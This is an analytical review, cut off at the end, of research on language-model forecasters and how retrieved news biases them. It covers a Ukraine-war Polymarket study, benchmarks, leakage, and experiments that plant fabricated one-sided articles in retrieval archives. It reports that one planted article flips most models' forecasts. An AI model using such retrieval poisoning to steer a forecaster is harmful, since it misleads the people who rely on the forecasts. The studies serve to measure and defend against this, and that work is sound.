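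But 50% is the wrong comparison for unlikely events. Suppose the contract on the town trades at 8 cents. Over the next week, there is a two-in-three chance that little happens and the price slips to 7 cents, and a one-in-three chance that the attacker makes progress and it rises to 10. The average price a week later is (7 + 7 + 10)/3 = 8 cents, so the current price is fair. Someone who raised the forecast at random would still see the price go the other way 67% of the time, which is in the middle of the range that the study found.

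*Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that a fair price is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its present value. The average move is therefore zero, but rises and falls need not be equally common. An unlikely event usually produces many small falls and a few large jumps. In this sample, 62 of 65 territorial contracts ended at zero, so falls must have been common.

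The researchers don't define when a push counts as wrong. They may have counted it as wrong when the forecast with context was further from the later price than the forecast without it. That test would have the same difficulty, because forecasts in condition A were already 2 points above that price on average, so an upward push from any cause would usually make them less accurate.

The reported p-value, below 10⁻⁶, is also too small to be believed. Elsewhere the researchers treat each market as one observation, because forecasts for the same market overlap in time. With one push for each of the 65 markets and 72% of the pushes wrong, the p-value would be about 0.0005. To get the reported value, the researchers must have counted many pushes from the same market as independent evidence.

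A better comparison would be the share of all seven-day windows in which the price fell. Another would be the share of upward pushes that were wrong after being shuffled at random among the forecast dates. The study's randomization tests flip the sign of each result to check whether an average differs from zero, so they don't measure how often an arbitrary upward push would be wrong.

Khandoga and colleagues checked whether the wording of the questions mattered by also asking whether Russia would *fail* to capture each place. When the control model's two answers contradicted each other, they did so in one direction by 47 to 1. The researchers interpret this as a sign that English military reporting is stronger evidence against failure than for capture, and say that the bias isn't an artifact of wording. But they give no average shift for the inverted questions, so it isn't clear whether the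 rise was the same size when "yes" meant a successful defense.

The same property of unlikely events affects the study's practical advice, which is to use the model's forecast only when it predicts a fall and otherwise to keep the current price. With this rule, forecasts that had been less accurate than the current price became more accurate. Flash's error dropped to 3.4% below the error from always repeating the current price, and Pro's to 3.3% below. GPT-5-mini's error was 0.8% below, but only when it was also given the Ukrainian sources. The researchers conclude that downward forecasts carry information and upward ones are mostly noise.

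That may be so, but a forecaster with no information can do the same. In the example above, repeating 8 cents gives an average absolute error of (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 cents. Always saying 7 gives (0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1 cent, which is 25% lower, even though those forecasts are too low on average. Guessing the typical result keeps absolute error low, and for an unlikely event the typical result is a small fall in price. Squared error reverses the ranking, with an average of 2 for the forecaster who says 8 and 3 for the one who says 7.

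The rule therefore needs to be compared with simply lowering every price by a point or so. It also needs to be tested on new markets, because the researchers report its results on the same markets that suggested it. Even a tendency of prices to fall would not guarantee a profit, and a high share of "no" results doesn't help a trader if prices already account for it. Polymarket's figures show 73.3% of all its markets resolving "no", but a bot that bet only on "no" lost money, according to Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket*.

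### What the news did by itself

The main text often describes condition D's results as the effect of English news, but only condition C added the news by itself. The table compares each model's average absolute error on territorial questions at seven days with the error from repeating the current price. Negative numbers mean the model's error was smaller.

| Material shown | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro (control) |
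|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: overview and current price | −5.3% | +3.5% | +12.9% | −10.4% |
| B: A plus price chart | −4.9% | +2.3% | +5.6% | −8.2% |
| C: A plus English news | −1.6% | +5.9% | +16.9% | −9.6% |
| D: chart, news, map and comments | +1.0% | +15.5% | +19.4% | −9.4% |
| D plus Ukrainian military sources | −1.8% | +12.3% | +15.5% | not run |

News alone made all three clean models less accurate. For Flash and GPT-5-mini, the loss of accuracy was about 60% of the loss with the full bundle (3.7 of 6.3 points and 4.0 of 6.5), but for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was only a fifth (2.4 of 12.0). Pro's forecasts also rose most in condition D, so its rise is the most likely to be partly due to the other materials. The chart seems harmless by itself, since Pro did slightly better with it. That leaves the map, the comments or some interaction between the materials. The comments are an obvious candidate,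 because commenters may have bet on the result.

Khandoga and colleagues report errors for condition C but do not report directional bias, so the study gives no figure for how far English news alone moved the forecasts toward capture. The 1.4-point average reflects the combined effect of several factors and is at best a rough guide to the effect of slanted articles.

### Whether the control model knew the outcomes

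The argument that the fault lies in the text depends on the control model. Khandoga and colleagues say this model's training data extends past the dates when the markets resolved. As evidence, they cite its bias of only +0.35 points in condition A and its error, which was 10.4% lower than the error from repeating the current price.

However, both Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* page and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page give the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, the month in which the question period began. If that is right, the model can't have learned the outcomes of markets that resolved later in the year. Stated cutoffs are not perfectly reliable, and Google released the model only in February 2026, so its training data may include some later text. But the good results could also mean that the model was a better forecaster. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026),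 describes it as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks at the time.

The clean models put the chance that Zelensky would wear a suit before June at 91% to 95%, reasoning that a papal funeral calls for formal dress. They gave too little weight to his having worn military clothing since the invasion as a political statement. The control model's forecast of 33% was much better, but it seems to reflect doubt rather than knowledge of the answer.

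Even if one of the models knew the outcomes, comparing the models would not show whether the corpus causes the errors. All four had similar error rates when context pushed their forecasts upward, which the researchers take to show that the rate comes from the corpus. But all four also forecast the same markets, and falling prices would produce similar rates in all of them.

### Verbs and citations in the models' reasoning

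To illustrate how the news might have its effect, Khandoga and colleagues analyzed 444 written explanations from condition D, one per question and model, and counted the verbs near each country's name. "Capture" appeared 143 times near Russia and 16 times near Ukraine, "seize" 14 times versus 1, and "advance into" 77 times versus 0. Depending on the model, offensive verbs appeared 2.3 to 3.7 times as often near Russia as near Ukraine. The explanations included "if Russia succeeds" 60 times but never "if Ukraine succeeds". Variants of "despite Ukrainian resistance, Russia continues to advance" appeared 30 times, and the reverse appeared 6 times.

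These counts are weak evidence about the news, because anyone explaining whether Russia will capture a town has to write about Russia capturing it, and an honest account of an offensive uses most of its attacking verbs for the attacker. Comparing them with counts from condition A, where the models had read no articles, would help, but the researchers don't give that comparison. The models' wording also doesn't track their bias. The control model wrote 37 of the 60 "if Russia succeeds" passages and described Russia in terms of success 14 times as often as failure, the highest ratio of the four, but it had the smallest bias in condition A. Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge that this model's framing didn't match its forecasts. They present the language analysis as an illustration and say their numerical results don't depend on it.

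They also recorded which sources the clean models cited in 2,130 explanations and how accurate the forecasts were. "Direction right" is the share of forecasts that were correct about whether the price would rise or fall. "Extra error" is the forecasts' error minus the error from using the current price as the forecast.

| Source cited | Share of explanations | Direction right if cited | Direction right if not | Extra error if cited |
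|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price movements | 76.9% | 56.7% | 54.5% | 8.6% |
| ISW | 51.5% | 50.9% | 61.8% | 11.3% |
| Russian officials | 43.0% | 61.9% | 51.9% | 1.4% |
| Ukrainian officials | 36.9% | 60.0% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Polymarket traders | 17.7% | 55.6% | 56.3% | 6.5% |
| Russian military bloggers | 6.7% | 54.8% | 56.3% | 11.9% |
| Ukrainian General Staff | 5.4% | 41.5% | 57.1% | 15.1% |
| DeepState (front-line map) | 3.8% | 56.1% | 56.2% | 1.0% |
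| Open-source analysts | 1.9% | 41.5% | 56.5% | 14.6% |

Think tanks supplied only 3.4% of the linked articles, but half the explanations cited ISW. Those forecasts were no better than chance at predicting direction. The researchers suggest that ISW's detailed and authoritative reports on offensive operations lead models to expect territorial change. They also suggest that forecasts citing Russian officials do well because the models treat the officials' statements as mere claims and discount them.

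The mix of questions could also explain this pattern. The table covers 2,130 explanations, or 710 per model, far more than the 382 territorial forecast dates, so it almost certainly mixes territorial and diplomatic questions. Models would naturally cite ISW on territorial questions, which Polymarket settles by ISW's map, and cite officials on negotiations. If the direction of prices was harder to forecast on territorial questions, forecasts citing ISW would do worse than those citing officials, however the models used either source. Separate tables for the two kinds of question would test this. Khandoga and colleagues warn that the figures are correlations and that forecasts citing ISW may concern harder markets.

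The forecasts in the row for Ukraine's General Staff had the largest extra error in the table, which fits poorly with the idea that Ukrainian military sources correct forecasts. However, there are only about 115 of them, and they may also come from harder markets.

### Adding sources from the other side

Adding the Ukrainian sources lowered the average territorial bias from 3.4 points to 3.2, with reductions of 0.3 points for Flash and GPT-5-mini and 0.1 for Pro. Flash's bias had risen by only half a point, so this removed more than half of that increase, while Pro kept 96% of its own increase. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that Pro's deeper reasoning amplifies the slant in English text, and they recommend choosing a more conservative model. They acknowledge that this rests on comparing one pair of models.

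Errors also fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points compared with condition D, but the improvement was not statistically significant for any model (p between 0.10 and 0.37). The Ukrainian sources gave the better forecasts in 37 of 65 markets for Flash and 32 of 65 for Pro. Bias was a small part of the error to begin with, and for the models whose forecasts moved furthest from the current price, most of the improvement came from less scatter rather than less bias. Condition A, which showed the models no news, still beat the version with Ukrainian sources for all three clean models, so on these figures showing no news was the best way to forecast next week's price.

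On diplomatic questions, the same sources raised the error by 5.9% for Flash and 5.8% for Pro compared with condition D, and did not change it for GPT-5-mini. English context alone had not hurt these forecasts, and had slightly helped Flash. The researchers treat the diplomatic questions as a placebo and conclude that the distortion is specific to questions about territory. A system that adds military bloggers to every question about Ukraine will make some of its forecasts worse, so it has to identify which questions they can help with.

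A larger doubt is that the reduction in bias may just be one slant offsetting another. All 16 Telegram channels represent Ukrainian perspectives. Five belong to active or reserve military figures, including brigade commanders, and one belongs to the General Staff. None is Russian, neutral or run by Western open-source analysts. Khandoga and colleagues chose this deliberately. They say the condition tests what the Ukrainian military ecosystem adds, not what balanced sourcing would do, and that adding sources is not the same as checking facts. But their formal model does not require the Ukrainian tilt to be small. A source that always said the town would hold would lower the bias score more than an accurate source would.

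Work on territorial disputes suggests that mixing opposed sources can make answers more consistent without making them more accurate. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) asked four models which country disputed territories such as Crimea belong to, in English and in the claimants' languages. The models retrieved state media either from only the country whose language the question was in or from every claimant. Pooling the claimants' media made every model's answers more consistent across languages, and narrowed the gap between the languages of the country in control and its rivals. It also produced the lowest agreement with an answer key based on Wikipedia. The models were old, and the questions were about ownership rather than future events. Wikipedia is also not a definitive authority on disputed land, so the drop in agreement may overstate the loss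 of accuracy.

*Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), an earlier benchmark of the same kind, found, more encouragingly, that documents in several languages improved consistency and reduced geopolitical bias. But its documents all came from Wikipedia, whose editors follow a common neutrality policy. State outlets have opposing interests and publish very different amounts. The sample that Li and colleagues used to compare Russian and Ukrainian state media contained 215,984 English-language articles from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. A search that drew on these articles in proportion to their numbers would return about 53 articles from Russia for every one from Ukraine.

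Khandoga and colleagues have become more careful about what their Ukrainian sources achieve. In the abstract in the *Proceedings of the Fifth Ukrainian Natural Language Processing Conference (UNLP 2026)* (2026), they say that the sources partially correct the distortion and that the method measures how far beliefs "fall from reality". In the fuller version of the paper, they claim that the sources reduce bias, but that accuracy improves only partially and depends on the model, and they describe the method as measuring deviation from "an external reference". They also warn that Ukrainian markets may not represent other conflicts and that 65 markets are too few to detect the smaller effects. They estimate that confirming a shift as small as Flash's would take about 215 markets.

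Testing more markets would still not show whether the Ukrainian sources corrected a slant or offset it with an opposite one. To find out, the researchers would have to add other material in separate runs, such as Russian military bloggers, neutral analysts of the front, and the same amount of Ukrainian text on an unrelated subject. If the unrelated text also lowered the forecasts by 0.2 points, the Ukrainian sources would have lowered them by diluting the English material. If the Russian bloggers raised the forecasts by as much as the Ukrainian sources lowered them, the forecasts would simply be moving toward whichever side supplied the text.

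## What retrieved news does to forecasts on resolved questions

Khandoga and colleagues could score forecasts against only three captures, all from one war. Other researchers have tested models with and without news on hundreds of resolved questions about films, share prices, elections and sport. In these tests, news improved the forecasts of most current models but misled them on some questions. Small models tended to treat coverage of an event as a sign that it would happen.

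### How live benchmarks work

Live benchmarks use questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no article can reveal the outcome. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is one of these. In *The Copier Line*, an analyst writing as Dominus (2026) examined its scoring code and 423,396 resolved forecasts. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and software generates the rest from databases of share prices, economic statistics and similar series. On a market question, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. The benchmark then subtracts the squared error of the market's price on the due date, so that easy questions don't inflate anyone's score.

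Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, compare two other live benchmarks, Prophet Arena and FutureX. Of the two, only Prophet Arena scores calibration, though FutureX lets agents do their own research. With any live benchmark, results can take weeks or months to arrive, and systems tested at different times answer different questions.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which bots compete with one another and with people. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots did not see their forecasts. Metaculus's own bots receive a news summary and a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. That reminder should counter any tendency to treat news of a possible event as evidence that the event will happen.

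### Where the best systems stand in late 2026

The 2024 system of Halawi and colleagues was still clearly behind the human crowd. The best systems now perform about as well as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It still uses the familiar steps of writing sub-questions, searching, filtering for relevance and combining several models' forecasts. The institute had earlier projected parity for late 2026, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

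ForecastBench's superforecasters made the human forecasts in this comparison once, in July 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human score. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasting, but the institute accepts that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for fall 2026.

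Metaculus avoids this problem because its people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer 2026 tournament, the ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Only the best bots matched the professionals; a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind them. Individual professionals also took the top four places in the combined ranking of people and bots.

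General-purpose models are about six months behind the specialized systems, by the estimate of Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

Markets are harder to beat than people. Dominus found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries did significantly worse than the market price in their prompts. None did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests, although Cassi's entry and the superforecasters' median did when tested individually. On the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), always saying 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9.

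A system can therefore rank well on market questions largely because it is given the market price. A visible price should also limit how much slanted articles distort a forecast, because it gives the model a reasonable number to stay near. These rankings don't show how well the system would forecast questions that no market has listed, where it has only the articles.

### How much news improves a forecast

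To find out what news contributes, researchers have to run the same model with and without it. Wang and colleagues made this comparison on 287 questions posed as of July 1, 2026, using eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model could make up to 100 tool calls per question to search for and read documents.

Retrieval improved all eight models' forecasts, by an average of 3.4 points on the Brier Index. In ordinary Brier scores, GPT-6 Astra improved from about 0.209 to 0.173 and the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B, from 0.247 to 0.233. Models that read more pages gained more. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without tools, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. Without retrieval, every model was less accurate than the market on the 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract. With retrieval, six of them scored within 3 points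 of the market, above or below it.

Retrieval did not help on every question. Wang and colleagues counted a question as failed if the models' average Brier score on it was above 0.25, the score for a forecast of 50%. With retrieval, 41 questions stopped failing and 11 started failing, while 76 failed with or without it. On geopolitics questions, retrieval helped little or made forecasts worse, and one model, Kimi K3, lost 4.8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that coverage of geopolitics before the forecast date consists largely of commentary and competing predictions. Slant is most likely in that kind of coverage, though they didn't measure it.

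Records of the agents' research show two errors that slanted coverage could easily cause. In one case, several models gave more weight to a launch window reported on social media than to a newer official statement, apparently because the unofficial report was more specific. In another, the models repeated the consensus forecast for a film's opening weekend. Every published forecast was too high, so more searching would not have helped.

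*Hindcast* (2026) found a similar overall benefit, with retrieval lowering the Brier score of eight of nine models. For Qwen3-32B, the score fell from 0.234 to 0.179. But *Hindcast* kept only markets where Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won, as Wang and colleagues point out, so it can't show how often coverage misleads.

### Topics where news made models less accurate

An earlier experiment found much less benefit. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) began with about 10,000 questions from prediction platforms, covering January to July 2025. They removed trivial ones, such as a daily coin flip, and sampled 150, with 25 on each of six topics. Four models, none of them still current, answered each question first with no outside information and then with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created. The table gives the share of correct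 yes-or-no answers with and without news.

| Topic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 44% → 56% | 48% → 52% | 40% → 68% | 56% → 60% |
| Sports | 48% → 60% | 48% → 64% | 60% → 56% | 52% → 56% |
| Politics | 68% → 64% | 64% → 68% | 72% → 68% | 64% → 72% |
| Geopolitics | 84% → 80% | 84% → 80% | 88% → 76% | 84% → 84% |
| Technology | 68% → 52% | 64% → 48% | 72% → 64% | 68% → 68% |
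| Entertainment | 68% → 56% | 68% → 40% | 64% → 44% | 52% → 56% |

News helped most in finance and did most harm in entertainment and technology. With news, GPT-5 did at least as well on all six topics and its total rose from 94 correct answers to 99, while the other three models each lost between three and six. Together with the results from Wang and colleagues, this suggests that stronger models make better use of the same kind of material.

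With only 25 questions per topic, each question is worth four percentage points. GPT-4.1 went from 10 correct answers to 17 in finance. If the news corrected seven answers and spoiled none, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. If it corrected nine and spoiled two, the probability rises to 6.5%. The totals don't show which happened. A fall like the one in entertainment, from 16 correct answers to 11, would occur by chance at least 6% of the time. Among 24 combinations of model and topic, one or two changes like these would not be surprising. Several models moving in the same direction is better evidence, but their results aren't independent because they all read the same snippets about the same 25 questions.

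The accuracy figures are also safer to use than the study's Brier scores. Karkar and Chopra asked each model for a yes or no and a "confidence" between 0 and 1, which they treated as the probability of "yes". GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of geopolitical questions without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40. Those two numbers are incompatible if the probabilities match the answers. A correct answer can add at most 0.25 to the squared error and a wrong one at most 1, so the score could not exceed

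0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34.

GPT-4.1 probably gave its confidence in its own answer at least sometimes, in which case a very confident "no" would have been scored as a very confident "yes".

Karkar and Chopra describe three errors and illustrate each with a question that a model got right without news and wrong with it. The first is recency bias, in which the latest headlines outweigh longer-run patterns. In the example, the model had to forecast whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13. Without news, it predicted that the index would not be, reasoning that it was having trouble getting past 6,000 and had few trading days left. After reading about record highs and analysts raising their targets to 6,100, the model predicted that the index would be above 6,050.

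Another question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, the model answered no, citing precedent and the difficulty of making policy. It switched to yes after reading headlines from April and May that called a rise to 150% likely. The question required the higher tariff to be in force by the deadline, and it wasn't. Karkar and Chopra call this error rumor overweighting.

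The third error, definition drift, has more to do with search than with slant. One question was whether applications to MATS, a recurring academic program, would open in March. The search mostly returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered a question about trucking instead.

The stock market and tariff examples show how true articles can skew a forecast. Reporters write about a tariff when someone proposes it, and rarely write that another week has passed without one. A reader who sees only those stories gets a lopsided sample of the evidence, even if no outlet favors either side. The examples don't show how common these errors are, since Karkar and Chopra chose them as illustrations and did not count the errors.

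### Articles that reveal the outcome

Karkar and Chopra also found that their date filter sometimes let through articles from after the cutoff, and they removed those articles. This problem, called leakage, can make news look far more useful than it is. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* measured leakage by having a language model rate each retrieved page from 0 (nothing useful from after the cutoff) to 4 (directly reveals the answer).

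| Share of questions with at least one such page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence of the outcome, or the answer itself | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

Most leaks of later information into search results have mundane causes. A search for pages from before November 2021 returned a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 but that its owners updated through 2023. An article from 2016 had a box of related stories that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Some pages carried the wrong date. Others revealed the answer by what they left out, such as a timeline of US-Iran conflict through 2025 that mentioned no war.

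The researchers then measured how much leakage improves a forecaster's score. They tested gpt-oss-120b on 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with only clean pages, but 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. Nearly all of the apparent benefit of retrieval in this test came from leakage.

That result probably understates how much clean news can help. The researchers selected questions with severe leaks, used one model, and gave it an average of 73 clean pages at once instead of letting it choose what to read. Wang and colleagues improved forecasts with an archive that contained only pages captured before the forecast date. The archive alone gave about four-fifths of the improvement they saw when they added live web search. A separate model screened the web pages for information from after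 the forecast date and withheld 16% of those it checked.

Even a low leakage rate can affect many questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a backtest in which an AI system matched superforecasters, but 1.65% of the search results contained leaks. If a system reads 60 results per question and leaks are spread at random, it will see at least one leak on 63% of questions. Leaks probably cluster on a few questions, so the true share would be lower.

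Leakage would also make a forecaster look more resistant to slant. Suppose a model reads nine articles that exaggerate the attacker's progress and one page with a sidebar mentioning that the town held. It will give the right answer, and the nine slanted articles will seem to have done no harm, but in real use the model would have to make its forecast before the sidebar existed.

### Revising a forecast after one headline

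The comparisons so far show whether news improves a forecast, but not whether the model changes it by the right amount. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested this with EvolveCast, introduced in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*. For 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news headline, they asked models for a probability before and after the headline, then compared the change with the change in the human crowd's forecast over the same period.

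Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models often moved their forecasts in the right direction, but not far enough. Their main results give little support for the claim about direction. The models matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) only 21% to 35% of the time, and random guessing would match it a third of the time. The evidence that the models moved too little is stronger. After the headline, every model was further from the crowd than before, as we would expect if the crowd's forecast moved and the models' forecasts barely changed.

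Part of the mismatch comes from the test. The models gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, while any movement in the crowd's forecast counted as a change. If the crowd moved from 31% to 32%, a model that stayed at 3 out of 10 was marked wrong. When Yuan and colleagues asked only whether the headline should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time.

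The two larger models agreed with the crowd less often when given the full series of headlines instead of only the latest. When asked directly about the direction, one of them also wrongly answered "up" more often on questions where the crowd had not moved (278 times compared with 221). The models tested had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the top systems on the leaderboards, so the results may not apply to those systems. But the same drift toward "yes" appears in the largest experiment on small models.

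### How articles move small models toward "yes"

Lu and Zhang tested three AI forecasters on 500 resolved ForecastBench questions, using articles from their news archive. Only 15% of the questions had resolved "yes". They began with clean runs, in which the forecasters saw only real articles. The first forecaster was a standard version of Qwen2.5-7B. The second was a cautious version of the same model, which was told to rely on base rates and kept fewer articles. The third used Hermes-3, an 8-billion-parameter model.

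| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no articles | 0.33 | 0.159 |
| Qwen, with articles | 0.49 | 0.250 |
| Cautious Qwen, with articles | 0.39 | 0.184 |
| Hermes, no articles | 0.42 | 0.192 |
| Hermes, with articles | 0.48 | 0.226 |
| Always 15% | 0.15 | 0.127 |

The articles contained some useful information, since they made both models slightly better at ranking questions from less to more likely. But they also pushed the forecasts up so far that both models' Brier scores got worse. Subtracting the same amount from every forecast, so that the average equals the base rate, reduces the Brier score by the square of the average bias. For Qwen, this leaves about 0.127 without articles (0.159 − 0.18²) and 0.134 with them (0.250 − 0.34²). About nine-tenths of the increase in Qwen's Brier score therefore came from a general shift toward "yes", which statistical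 recalibration can reduce.

Bias made up less than a tenth of the models' squared error in the Ukraine study, but nearly half of Qwen's in Lu and Zhang's. The two studies differ in many ways, but the Ukraine models were stronger and were given the current market price, both of which should keep forecasts from going too high. Lu and Zhang's forecasters were not given market prices. All of them did worse than a constant forecast of 15%, and much worse than the market prices, which scored 0.074.

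### One-sided and balanced articles

Lu and Zhang then added five fabricated articles per question to the archive, written to support "yes", to support "no" or to give both sides equal weight. The balanced articles served as a placebo, since any change they caused in the forecast had to come from adding relevant text rather than from its slant. The table shows the average change from the clean forecast, in percentage points, and the resulting Brier score.

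| Added articles | Qwen: change | Qwen: Brier | Cautious Qwen: change | Cautious Qwen: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.184 |
| Five balanced | +3.6 | 0.272 | +7.0 | 0.227 |
| Five for "yes" | +21.5 | 0.451 | +29.0 | 0.432 |
| Five for "no" | −9.7 | 0.217 | −7.7 | 0.177 |

The balanced articles raised the forecasts and made them less accurate, as one would expect from false balance when only 15% of the events happened. Without the placebo, Lu and Zhang would have overestimated the effect of slant toward "yes" and underestimated the effect of slant toward "no". Relative to the placebo, slant moved the standard forecaster 17.9 points toward "yes" and 13.3 toward "no", a much smaller difference than they would have found without it.

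Switching from five added articles for "no" to five for "yes" raised the standard forecaster's forecast by 31 points and the cautious one's by 37. The cautious forecaster, which had instructions about base rates, made better forecasts on real news, but the instructions did not protect it from one-sided text. Its filter also kept fewer articles, so the added ones made up a larger share of what it read. Lu and Zhang changed the instructions and the filter together, so their results don't show the effect of each one separately.

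One-sided articles for "no" improved the Brier score, even though their contents were invented, because they lowered forecasts that were far too high toward the base rate. Slanted sources can therefore make a forecaster more accurate, so you can't measure how much the slant affects it from its accuracy alone.

The first added article had the largest effect. One article for "yes" raised the standard forecaster's average forecast by 13 points, five raised it by 21.5, and ten by 27. After the first, each of the next four added about 2 points and each of the last five about 1. The added articles' share of what the model read also mattered. When they made up at least three-quarters of the articles it kept, the average rise was 39 points.

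The publisher's name made almost no difference. Lu and Zhang labeled the same articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets most common in the archive, and the forecasts rose by 21.5, 21.2 and 21.4 points, respectively. They conclude that the forecaster ignores where an article comes from. But the forecaster may not have seen the publisher's name, because it read bullet-point summaries, and the instructions for writing them covered facts and figures but not the publisher. Experiments that put an outlet's name beside its text are a better test of whether models discount sources.

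### Forecasting from each article separately

Lu and Zhang also had the model make one forecast from each article and one with no article, then took the median, instead of giving it all the articles at once. On real news, this improved the standard forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. The model had been treating a large number of articles as evidence in itself, which pushed its forecasts up, and it could no longer do this when it saw at most one article at a time.

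It also reduced the effect of added articles on the forecast. One added article for "yes" raised the forecast by 2.8 points instead of 13, and five raised it by 13.2 points instead of 21.5.

For example, suppose a model reads seven articles about the Ukrainian town separately and forecasts 5%, 5%, 6%, 7%, 8%, 30% and 40%. The average is about 14%, but the median is 7%, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the two high forecasts are. If four of the seven articles are slanted the same way and the forecasts are 5%, 6%, 7%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, the median is 25%. The method protects against slant in a minority of the articles, but it would do little about an archive like the mostly Western one in the Ukraine study if most of those outlets leaned the same way.

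Reading articles separately also prevents the model from drawing conclusions that depend on combining facts from different articles, such as when one reports a cut road and another reports how much ammunition the defenders have left. On these questions, that loss was smaller than the gain, but the score of 0.222 is still worse than the 0.159 that the same model scored with no articles.

### Larger models and genuine articles

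In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) placed one fabricated article in the context of five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, that are newer than the ones Lu and Zhang tested. When a model's own forecast had opposed the article, it switched sides 74% to 82% of the time. These results give little reason to expect that larger models will be more skeptical, which Lu and Zhang suggest is possible.

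Systems that combine many forecasts were not reliably safer. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading ones, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, from their published descriptions and compared them with a single model that searches once. The table shows how often each switched sides when the researchers made sure it read the article.

| System | Stocks | Sports | Politics | Economic releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
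| Single model, one search | 80% | 51% | 88% | 83% |
| AIA Forecaster | 54% | 31% | 63% | 62% |
| Grok system | 93% | 33% | 77% | 69% |

The AIA Forecaster switched less often than the single model on every topic, but it lost that advantage when the systems had to find the article themselves. Its ten agents searched so widely that they found the article in 88% to 98% of runs, depending on the topic, compared with 17% to 33% for the single model. The AIA Forecaster then switched as often as the single model on stocks (33% each) and more often on the other three topics. On political questions, it switched 63% of the time, compared with 31% for the single model.

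These figures are a poor guide to the effect of ordinary slant. A fabricated article reports an event that never happened, and a model that accepts the report as true should change its forecast a lot. In one of Lu and Zhang's examples, a model raised its probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent from 15% to 95% after reading invented reports of the company's financial collapse. If those reports had been true, 95% would have been sensible. A slanted article usually reports real events and leaves others out, so it gives the model less reason to change its forecast.

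Zhang and Stadie also tested genuine articles in the same position, and these changed the forecast about a third as often as the fabricated ones. Genuine articles are closer to what a forecaster normally reads, but the researchers did not choose them for their slant, and some of the changes were presumably justified. Lu and Zhang found a few cases in their clean runs where real coverage made the forecast badly wrong, including a question affected by reports of an apology letter from Zelensky to Trump. Neither study compares true articles that favor "yes" with true articles that favor "no" on the same question, which would be needed to measure directly how much real slant shifts forecasts.

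Zhang and Stadie gave a model two fabricated articles, one on each side of a question. In its reasoning, the model noted that the articles conflicted, but it then gave a more confident forecast than it had with neither article, favoring the side of whichever one it weighted more heavily. The researchers had expected the opposing articles to make the model less certain.

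## Answers on disputed questions when one side has more documents

Yang and colleagues tested documents that were both true and one-sided, whereas Lu and Zhang added fabricated articles to a forecaster's archive, and Zhang and Stadie used genuine articles that were not chosen for slant. Most of Yang and colleagues' questions were about policy, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription, so no later event can show which answer was right. They measured which side the answers took and found that adding a handful of documents per topic shifted the answers substantially.

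### Adding true documents on one side

The 210 questions covered 42 topics. The archive held 51,898 documents, including 1,478 passages from ProCon, a website that publishes arguments for and against disputed policies. For each topic, the researchers added two, four, five or seven short documents that all took the same side. A language model wrote these documents by reworking ProCon passages. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and judged all 252 to be one-sided and supported by their sources.

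The system retrieved the five top-ranked documents for each question, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an answer of three to five sentences. A second model, GPT-5 mini, labeled each answer's stance as for (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1). The stance score is the average label,

s = (1/|Q′|) Σ v(a_q),

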